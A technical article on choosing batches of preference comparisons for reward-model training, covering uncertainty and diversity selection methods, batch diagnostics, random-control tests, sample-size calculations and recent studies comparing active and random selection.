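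Frequent updates matter most at the beginning, because the second 5,000 labels roughly double the information about the weights, while the last 5,000 add about a fifth. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this idea in an algorithm that updates the model only when the determinant of the information matrix has grown enough. All the questions between updates can be asked in parallel.

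### Methods that suffer when rounds are few

With weekly deliveries, the developer selects all six batches using only five versions of the reward model. Top-k selection by uncertainty loses the most from this, because it takes 5,000 comparisons from a single set of scores. Zhao and Jun's rule also depends on the predicted reward gaps, so it needs labels to identify close comparisons.

D-optimal selection is less sensitive, because its scores change mostly in response to the comparisons it has already chosen. A short contract would also end before much of the slowdown Zhao and Jun observed could appear. The farthest-point method on frozen embeddings loses nothing, but it can't improve as labels arrive.

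The prompt-entropy method falls between these extremes. Melo and colleagues found that the diversity term had the most influence on early batches, when the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were poor, and that its influence then declined without retuning. However, they used 75 rounds of 320 comparisons, so the 33% saving may not carry over to six rounds of 5,000.

### A worked pipeline

Suppose each weekly batch has quotas of 3,500 general comparisons in English, 500 in Spanish, 500 in German and 500 in mathematics. Before the contract starts, the developer does the following:

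1. Remove exact duplicates and broken responses.
2. Run the remaining comparisons through a frozen language model once and store the difference vectors.
3. Use the hand check of nearest neighbours to set the width of the Gaussian kernel.
4. Train an ensemble of small networks on public preference data.

Each week then has these steps:

1. Retrain the ensemble on all the accepted labels and calculate a BALD score for every comparison left in the pool.
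2. Apply the cap per prompt, then shortlist four times as many comparisons as each quota needs. This gives 14,000 general comparisons and 2,000 for each of the other three quotas.
3. Run the fast greedy DPP on the pending comparisons first, using a kernel that counts swapped copies as similar.
4. Continue with the new choices, beginning with the quota that offers the least variety.
5. Send the batch to the vendor, with each quota in the order of selection.

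With 5,000 pending comparisons and 20,000 on the shortlists, the selection takes about 2.3 × 10¹² multiply-adds, or 23 seconds at the assumed rate. The lists take up 1 GB. Retraining and the vendor's checks will take much longer than the selection.

A developer who doesn't want to tune a kernel can use successive elimination instead of the DPP. For a shortlist of 20,000, this method needs 200 million distances, which take up 0.8 GB. If a candidate is too close to a pending comparison, the method should drop the candidate, never the pending comparison.

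### Choosing by batch size and number of rounds

The table below is a starting point for other schedules. Its boundaries come from the costs above and from experiments that mostly used images or small batches.

| Batch size | Number of rounds | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10 | Many | BatchBALD |
| Tens to about 1,000 | Ten or more | Sequential greedy D-optimal selection on a small last layer |
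| Thousands | Fewer than ten | BALD shortlist of about four times the batch, then a fast greedy DPP or successive elimination |
| 100,000 or more | Any | Cluster-Margin with BALD in place of the margin |
| Any size, with no labels or starting model | First batch only | Farthest-point coreset on frozen embeddings |

If the pool has many comparisons per prompt and the developer can't cap them tightly, BALD with prompt-entropy counts is a good alternative for batches of hundreds or thousands. It takes less than a second per batch after the one-off search, and it is the only method here with a reported saving on human preference labels with batches of several hundred.

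## Checking a batch and testing it against random selection

A selection program can run without errors and still fill a batch with near copies or broken responses, for instance because the kernel was too wide or the shortlist too short. A developer can catch most such failures before paying for labels by comparing the batch with random batches of the same size. The developer needs a test with real annotators to find out whether the selected comparisons train a better reward model than random ones.

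### Distinct prompts and near copies

The quickest check is to count the distinct prompts in the batch and compare that number with the count expected from a random batch, since even a random batch repeats some prompts. Suppose the pool of 100,000 comparisons has ten for each of 10,000 prompts. A random batch of 5,000 misses any given prompt with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so it covers about 4,000 prompts. A selected batch of the same size with only 2,500 prompts repeats prompts far more than chance would.

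Next, the developer measures each comparison's distance to its nearest neighbour in the batch or among the pending comparisons, using the smaller of ‖d − d′‖ and ‖d + d′‖ so that swapped copies count, and calculates the share of distances below the cut-off from the hand check. The random batches must be the same size as the selected one, because neighbours get closer as a batch grows. Twenty random batches are easy to draw and show how much the share varies by chance. A selected batch may reasonably have slightly more near copies than a random one, since it comes from the uncertain part of the pool, but several times as many is a bad sign.

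### The effective number of comparisons

A single number for the whole batch comes from *The Vendi Score* (2022). Let S be the matrix of similarities between the n comparisons in the batch, scaled so that each has a similarity of 1 with itself, and let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of S/n. They add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score runs from 1, when all the comparisons are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. A score of m means the batch is as diverse as m completely dissimilar comparisons. The near copies in the first DPP example, with a similarity of 0.95, score 1.12, while the pair with a similarity of 0.1 scores 1.99.

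Mean pairwise distance is more popular than the Vendi score but much less sensitive to repetition. Suppose a batch of 100 has ten copies of each of ten unrelated questions, and any two different questions are 1.41 apart. Only 9% of the pairs are copies, so the mean distance is 1.29, compared with 1.41 for 100 unrelated questions. The Vendi score falls from 100 to 10.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 such measures on artificial vectors and on sentences from Wikipedia. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them and how far apart the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. They advise against mean pairwise distance. On Wikipedia text, the Vendi score had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true order, compared with 0.88 for graph entropy. The average distance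 to the nearest neighbour had a correlation of 0.82, and they recommend it as one of two measures for detecting how many topics a dataset covers.

The developer needs to choose the similarity measure as carefully here as for a DPP. If a Gaussian kernel is too narrow, every batch of 5,000 scores close to 5,000. A batch selected by a DPP will also tend to score well under that DPP's own kernel, whether or not the kernel reflects what annotators care about. The developer should therefore repeat the calculation with embeddings from another model. Su and colleagues found that some measures behaved quite differently when they changed the embedding model.

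### Batches that are diverse because they are full of nonsense

Broken responses and garbled prompts are unlike everything else, so they improve all these figures. The invented results below show the patterns to look for in a batch of 5,000:

| Batch | Distinct prompts | Comparisons with a near copy | Vendi score | Unusable comparisons among 50 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 10% | 2,900 | 1 |
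| Repetitive | 45% | 60% | 900 | 2 |
| Full of outliers | 94% | 1% | 4,300 | 14 |
| Sound | 90% | 5% | 3,200 | 1 |

The third batch has the best diversity figures, but you can only find its problem by reading it. A Vendi score or typical neighbour distance far above the range for randomly selected batches is therefore a reason to look more closely.

Outliers can also be well-formed questions that nobody can answer reliably. *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021) traced the failure of active learning on questions about images to the 25% to 30% of the pool that was hard for models to learn. Removing half of the pool, mostly such examples, made active learning two to three times as label-efficient relative to random selection. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) also reports poor results for every active method it tested, and lists ambiguity, missing information,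 a need for specialist skills and labelling errors as possible causes. Both studies used labelled data to identify the hard examples, and a developer doesn't have those labels before sending a batch to annotators.

Reading 50 comparisons from the batch is a rough substitute. The person reading them should see them mixed with 50 from a random batch, without knowing which are which, and mark any that are broken or unanswerable. If 10 of the batch's 50 are unusable, the true share in the batch is probably between 11% and 33%. If none are, it could still be as high as 6%.

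Reading 50 randomly chosen comparisons reveals almost nothing about repetition in a batch. Even if every comparison in a batch of 5,000 had exactly one duplicate, a random sample of 50 would include both a comparison and its duplicate only about a quarter of the time. The person checking the batch should therefore see each sampled comparison next to its nearest neighbour in the batch. It also helps to read the 20 comparisons farthest from their nearest neighbours, because nonsense tends to be among them.

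### Repeating some comparisons on purpose

After removing accidental repeats, the developer should send some randomly chosen comparisons to a second annotator to measure how often people agree. A sample of 500 measures the agreement rate to within about four percentage points. The sample has to be random because agreement on the most uncertain comparisons would understate agreement on the rest.

Agreement between annotators limits how accurate any reward model can appear. Suppose two annotators agree 72% of the time. If every comparison is equally hard, each annotator gives the more popular answer 83% of the time, so a perfect model would match 83% of individual labels. If instead annotators are unanimous on 44% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, they still agree 72% of the time, but a perfect model would match only 72% of labels. The highest accuracy a model can reach is between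 these two figures, so a model at 70% may have little room to improve.

Repeated labels also show whether the selection rule is choosing noisy comparisons. If annotators agree on 72% of random comparisons but only 58% of selected ones, many of the selected comparisons are probably close calls that more labels won't settle. Some drop in agreement is normal, since selecting by model uncertainty tends to pick harder comparisons, but a large drop suggests that the ensemble isn't separating epistemic uncertainty from label noise.

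### A random control batch in the same week

The fairest test splits each weekly delivery in two. The selection method chooses 2,500 comparisons, and the other 2,500 come from the pool at random. The developer shuffles them into one queue so that every annotator labels some from each half without knowing which is which. A batch from an earlier week can't serve as the control, because label quality can change during a contract.

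Each half needs its own reward model. The model that guides selection trains only on the starting data and the selected labels, while the control model trains on the same starting data and the random labels. After six weeks, each has 15,000 new labels. The developer can then train the final model on all 30,000, so little is wasted. A smaller version starts from the same model and tests 1,000 random comparisons against the first 1,000 of a sequential greedy batch, but it covers only one round.

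The selected and random halves should come from the same cleaned pool with the same quotas. If only the selected half has a cap per prompt, the test can't separate the effect of the cap from the effect of the selection method. Adding a third group, chosen at random with the same cap, would separate them. If this group did as well as the selected group, the developer could drop the ensemble and keep the cap.

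The test comparisons must also be chosen at random. Selected comparisons are unusually hard for the model used to select them and overrepresent cases where its predictions were uncertain, so accuracy on them doesn't predict accuracy on ordinary responses. The developer should set the test prompts aside before the first round and remove all their comparisons from the pool. Otherwise a model may be trained on one pair of responses to a prompt and tested on a closely related pair.

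### How many test comparisons are enough

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives three inputs for the size of such a test: the accepted risk of a false alarm, the desired chance of detecting a real difference, and the smallest difference worth detecting. With the usual 5% risk and 80% chance, the number of test comparisons is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

If each model has its own test set, the variance is the sum of p(1 − p) for the two models, where p is a model's accuracy. When both accuracies are near 70%, this sum is about 0.42, so detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 33,000 comparisons in each set.

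Testing both models on the same set of comparisons requires far fewer comparisons. Most of them don't help separate the models, because both models get them right or both get them wrong. If exactly one model is right on 10% of the comparisons, the variance is about 0.10 and the test needs about 7,800 comparisons. About 780 of these separate the models, and with a one-point lead the better model wins roughly 429 to 351. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as standard for such paired data, is used to check whether a split that uneven could be due to chance.

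| Difference in accuracy | Separate test sets, each | Same set, models differ on 10% | Same set, models differ on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33,000 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 8,100 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 3,600 | 900 | 1,700 |
| 5 points | 1,200 | 300 | 600 |

The saving from paired testing depends on how often the models differ. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard and found that paired tests needed fewer items than unpaired tests, by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns that adapting the output of common two-sample calculators to paired data can easily give half the number of items needed.

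The formula assumes that test comparisons are independent, so the test set should ideally include only one per prompt. It also treats the two reward models as fixed, which leaves out variation between training runs. If retraining with a different random seed shifts accuracy by half a point, a one-point lead from a single pair of models is weak evidence, however large the test set. The developer should train each model several times with different seeds and average the accuracies.

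At five minutes each, 7,800 test labels take 650 hours, and that is about a quarter of the labels in the whole contract. A one-point difference may still be worth testing for. Suppose random selection reaches 70% accuracy after 20,000 labels and 71% after 30,000. A method that reaches 71% after 20,000 is only one point ahead, but it saves a third of the labels. A developer who can't collect 7,800 test labels can test for a difference of two or three points instead, but should then report a null result as "no large difference" rather than "no difference".

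### "Random Is Hard to Beat"

Large tests with human controls are rare, so most of the recent evidence comes from AI annotators. The most discouraging evidence is from an April 2026 study by Oh and colleagues. They compared active and random selection while training four language models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B) with direct preference optimisation. The labels came from three reward models (the weak DeBERTa, the stronger Skywork and the safety model Beaver) or from three sizes of GPT-5. They mainly measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to that of the same model before preference training.

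| Task | Combinations of model and judge | Active selection had the higher win rate | Random selection had the higher win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| General instructions | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Many of these gaps were smaller than the variation between the three runs of each experiment. With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B won 54.7% of the time after random selection and 49.0% after active selection, so active selection did not improve it over the starting model.

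Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random selection. The extra time, nearly three minutes, matters when an AI labels each comparison in moments, but it would hardly be noticeable with human annotators who take five minutes per judgment.

The clearest benefit of active selection was steadier training for Gemma-2B, which was prone to collapse. On harmlessness with Beaver's labels, random selection lowered its average score on seven general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, which suggests that one run failed badly. Active selection barely changed the average. On general instructions, however, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points under both methods with Skywork's labels, and with DeBERTa's labels Llama lost nine points under active selection but improved under random selection.

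Oh and colleagues tested one uncertainty-based method and no diversity-based method, and they name coresets and BADGE-style hybrids as future work. Their result is therefore evidence only against the uncertainty-based method they tested, in that setting.

### ActiveUltraFeedback

In ActiveUltraFeedback, presented at ICML 2026, Melikidze and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a wider set of methods. For each prompt, the system chooses one pair from 30 models' responses, using an ensemble of 20 small networks to estimate rewards and uncertainty. A large Qwen model labels the pair, and the system retrains the ensemble after every 64 prompts. To evaluate each resulting dataset, they trained a new reward model and, separately, a new language model on it.

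The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The language-model score averages four benchmarks, and the reward-model score is from RewardBench 2.

| Method | Pair it chooses | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses and one of the others | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30, after scoring every one | 11.1 | 31.8 |
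| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a small Qwen model | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | Pair with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that are plausibly the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A reliably good response and its strongest rival | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS (new) | One plausibly best and one plausibly worst response | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB (new) | Pair with the largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |

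Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.8 points for language models or 2 points for reward models. By that standard, both new methods beat random selection on both measures. The headline claim that one-sixth of the labels is enough applies to the language models, which did better with 5,000 to 10,000 selected labels than with 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected labels, about a third fewer, to match the full dataset without active selection.

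Even that smaller gain is uncertain. In a separate check with five random seeds, DRTS improved the reward model by an average of 27.7 points and DeltaUCB by 28.2, almost the same as random selection in the main comparison. The check may have used different settings, since the team tuned each method separately for language models and reward models. But they tuned the methods using the benchmark scores, which favours methods with more settings to tune.

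None of the selection rules accounts for diversity within the batch. Each choice is based only on one prompt's responses, regardless of the other 63 prompts in the batch. The system also never chooses between prompts, because it labels one pair for every prompt in the dataset. This alone prevents the worst repetition, and the 30 models supply varied responses. Melikidze and colleagues leave explicit diversity constraints to future work, but they attribute random selection's good reward-model results to its diversity and DeltaQwen's poor results to a lack of it, since DeltaQwen always compares the same two models.

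### Two explanations for random selection's success

One explanation is that random batches are already diverse enough. A random draw from a large pool with one pair per prompt contains few near-duplicates to remove. The DeltaQwen result supports this, as does random selection's strong performance in both 2026 studies, which used fresh or varied responses. The explanation also fits the Reddit experiments, in which BALD's repetitive batches did no better than random ones.

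The other explanation is that the tests used weak selectors. Oh and colleagues tried one rule, which favoured pairs whose outcome the model could already predict. The Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB methods are meant to find the best response, not to train a good reward model. Better-suited rules have beaten random selection. BAL-PM and Zhao and Jun's rule did so on human labels, and D-optimal selection did so in Shen and colleagues' benchmark. Even InfoMax, which considers only uncertainty, beat random selection on reward models by about three points with one set of prompts and by just under the table's two-point threshold with another.

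The two explanations are compatible. Random selection produces diverse batches without a diversity term but ignores uncertainty, while top-k selection uses uncertainty but ignores diversity, so they can easily perform equally well. BAL-PM's result suggests that a method that uses both can outperform either. The size of that advantage should depend on how repetitive the pool is, which the diagnostics can measure. If random batches from a developer's own pool contain almost no near copies, a diversity term can only reduce the redundancy introduced by selecting on uncertainty, and any gain over random selection has to come from the uncertainty scores.

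### What simulated annotators leave out

To avoid the cost of new human labels, nearly all these experiments either use a gold reward model or AI judge to label comparisons, or hide the labels of an existing dataset and reveal them on request. Both methods can make active selection look better than it would be with new human labels.

A gold reward model that always prefers the higher-scoring response gives the same answer every time, so repeating a comparison adds no information. This exaggerates the harm done by near copies. The model also labels close calls consistently, so uncertainty sampling can't waste labels on questions without a clear answer, a problem Gleave and Irving suspected with human labels. A reward model may also be easier to imitate than a person.

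The choice of simulated annotator can also change the result. Melikidze and colleagues found that labelling with a reward model produced much worse language models than labelling with their AI judge, even though the reward model had a higher RewardBench 2 score. In an extreme case from Oh and colleagues, Gemma-2B learned to give empty responses to every prompt, yet Beaver still rated it above the original model more than 70% of the time.

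Developers can make a gold model's labels more realistic by sampling each one from its Bradley-Terry probability and scaling the model's rewards until two simulated annotators agree about as often as real ones do. This adds random noise, but it doesn't simulate fatigue, misunderstood instructions or differences between vendors.

Existing human datasets contain real label noise, but only one sample of it. Zhao and Jun point out that all 50 of their runs used the same labels and differed only in the split between training and test data. The spread between runs therefore leaves out the variation that a new set of annotators would bring. The original annotators also saw hard and easy comparisons in their natural mix. A selected batch may contain hardly any easy ones, and people who judge hard comparisons all day may become slower or less careful. Relabelling an old dataset with an AI judge removes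 the human noise and keeps responses from models that are now years out of date.

A robotics study suggests that the difference between simulated and real annotators matters. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) developed a more efficient way to track a reward model's uncertainty. The method did well when simulated annotators answered according to the true reward, but with labels from real crowd workers, none of the active versions tested beat the same version with random selection.
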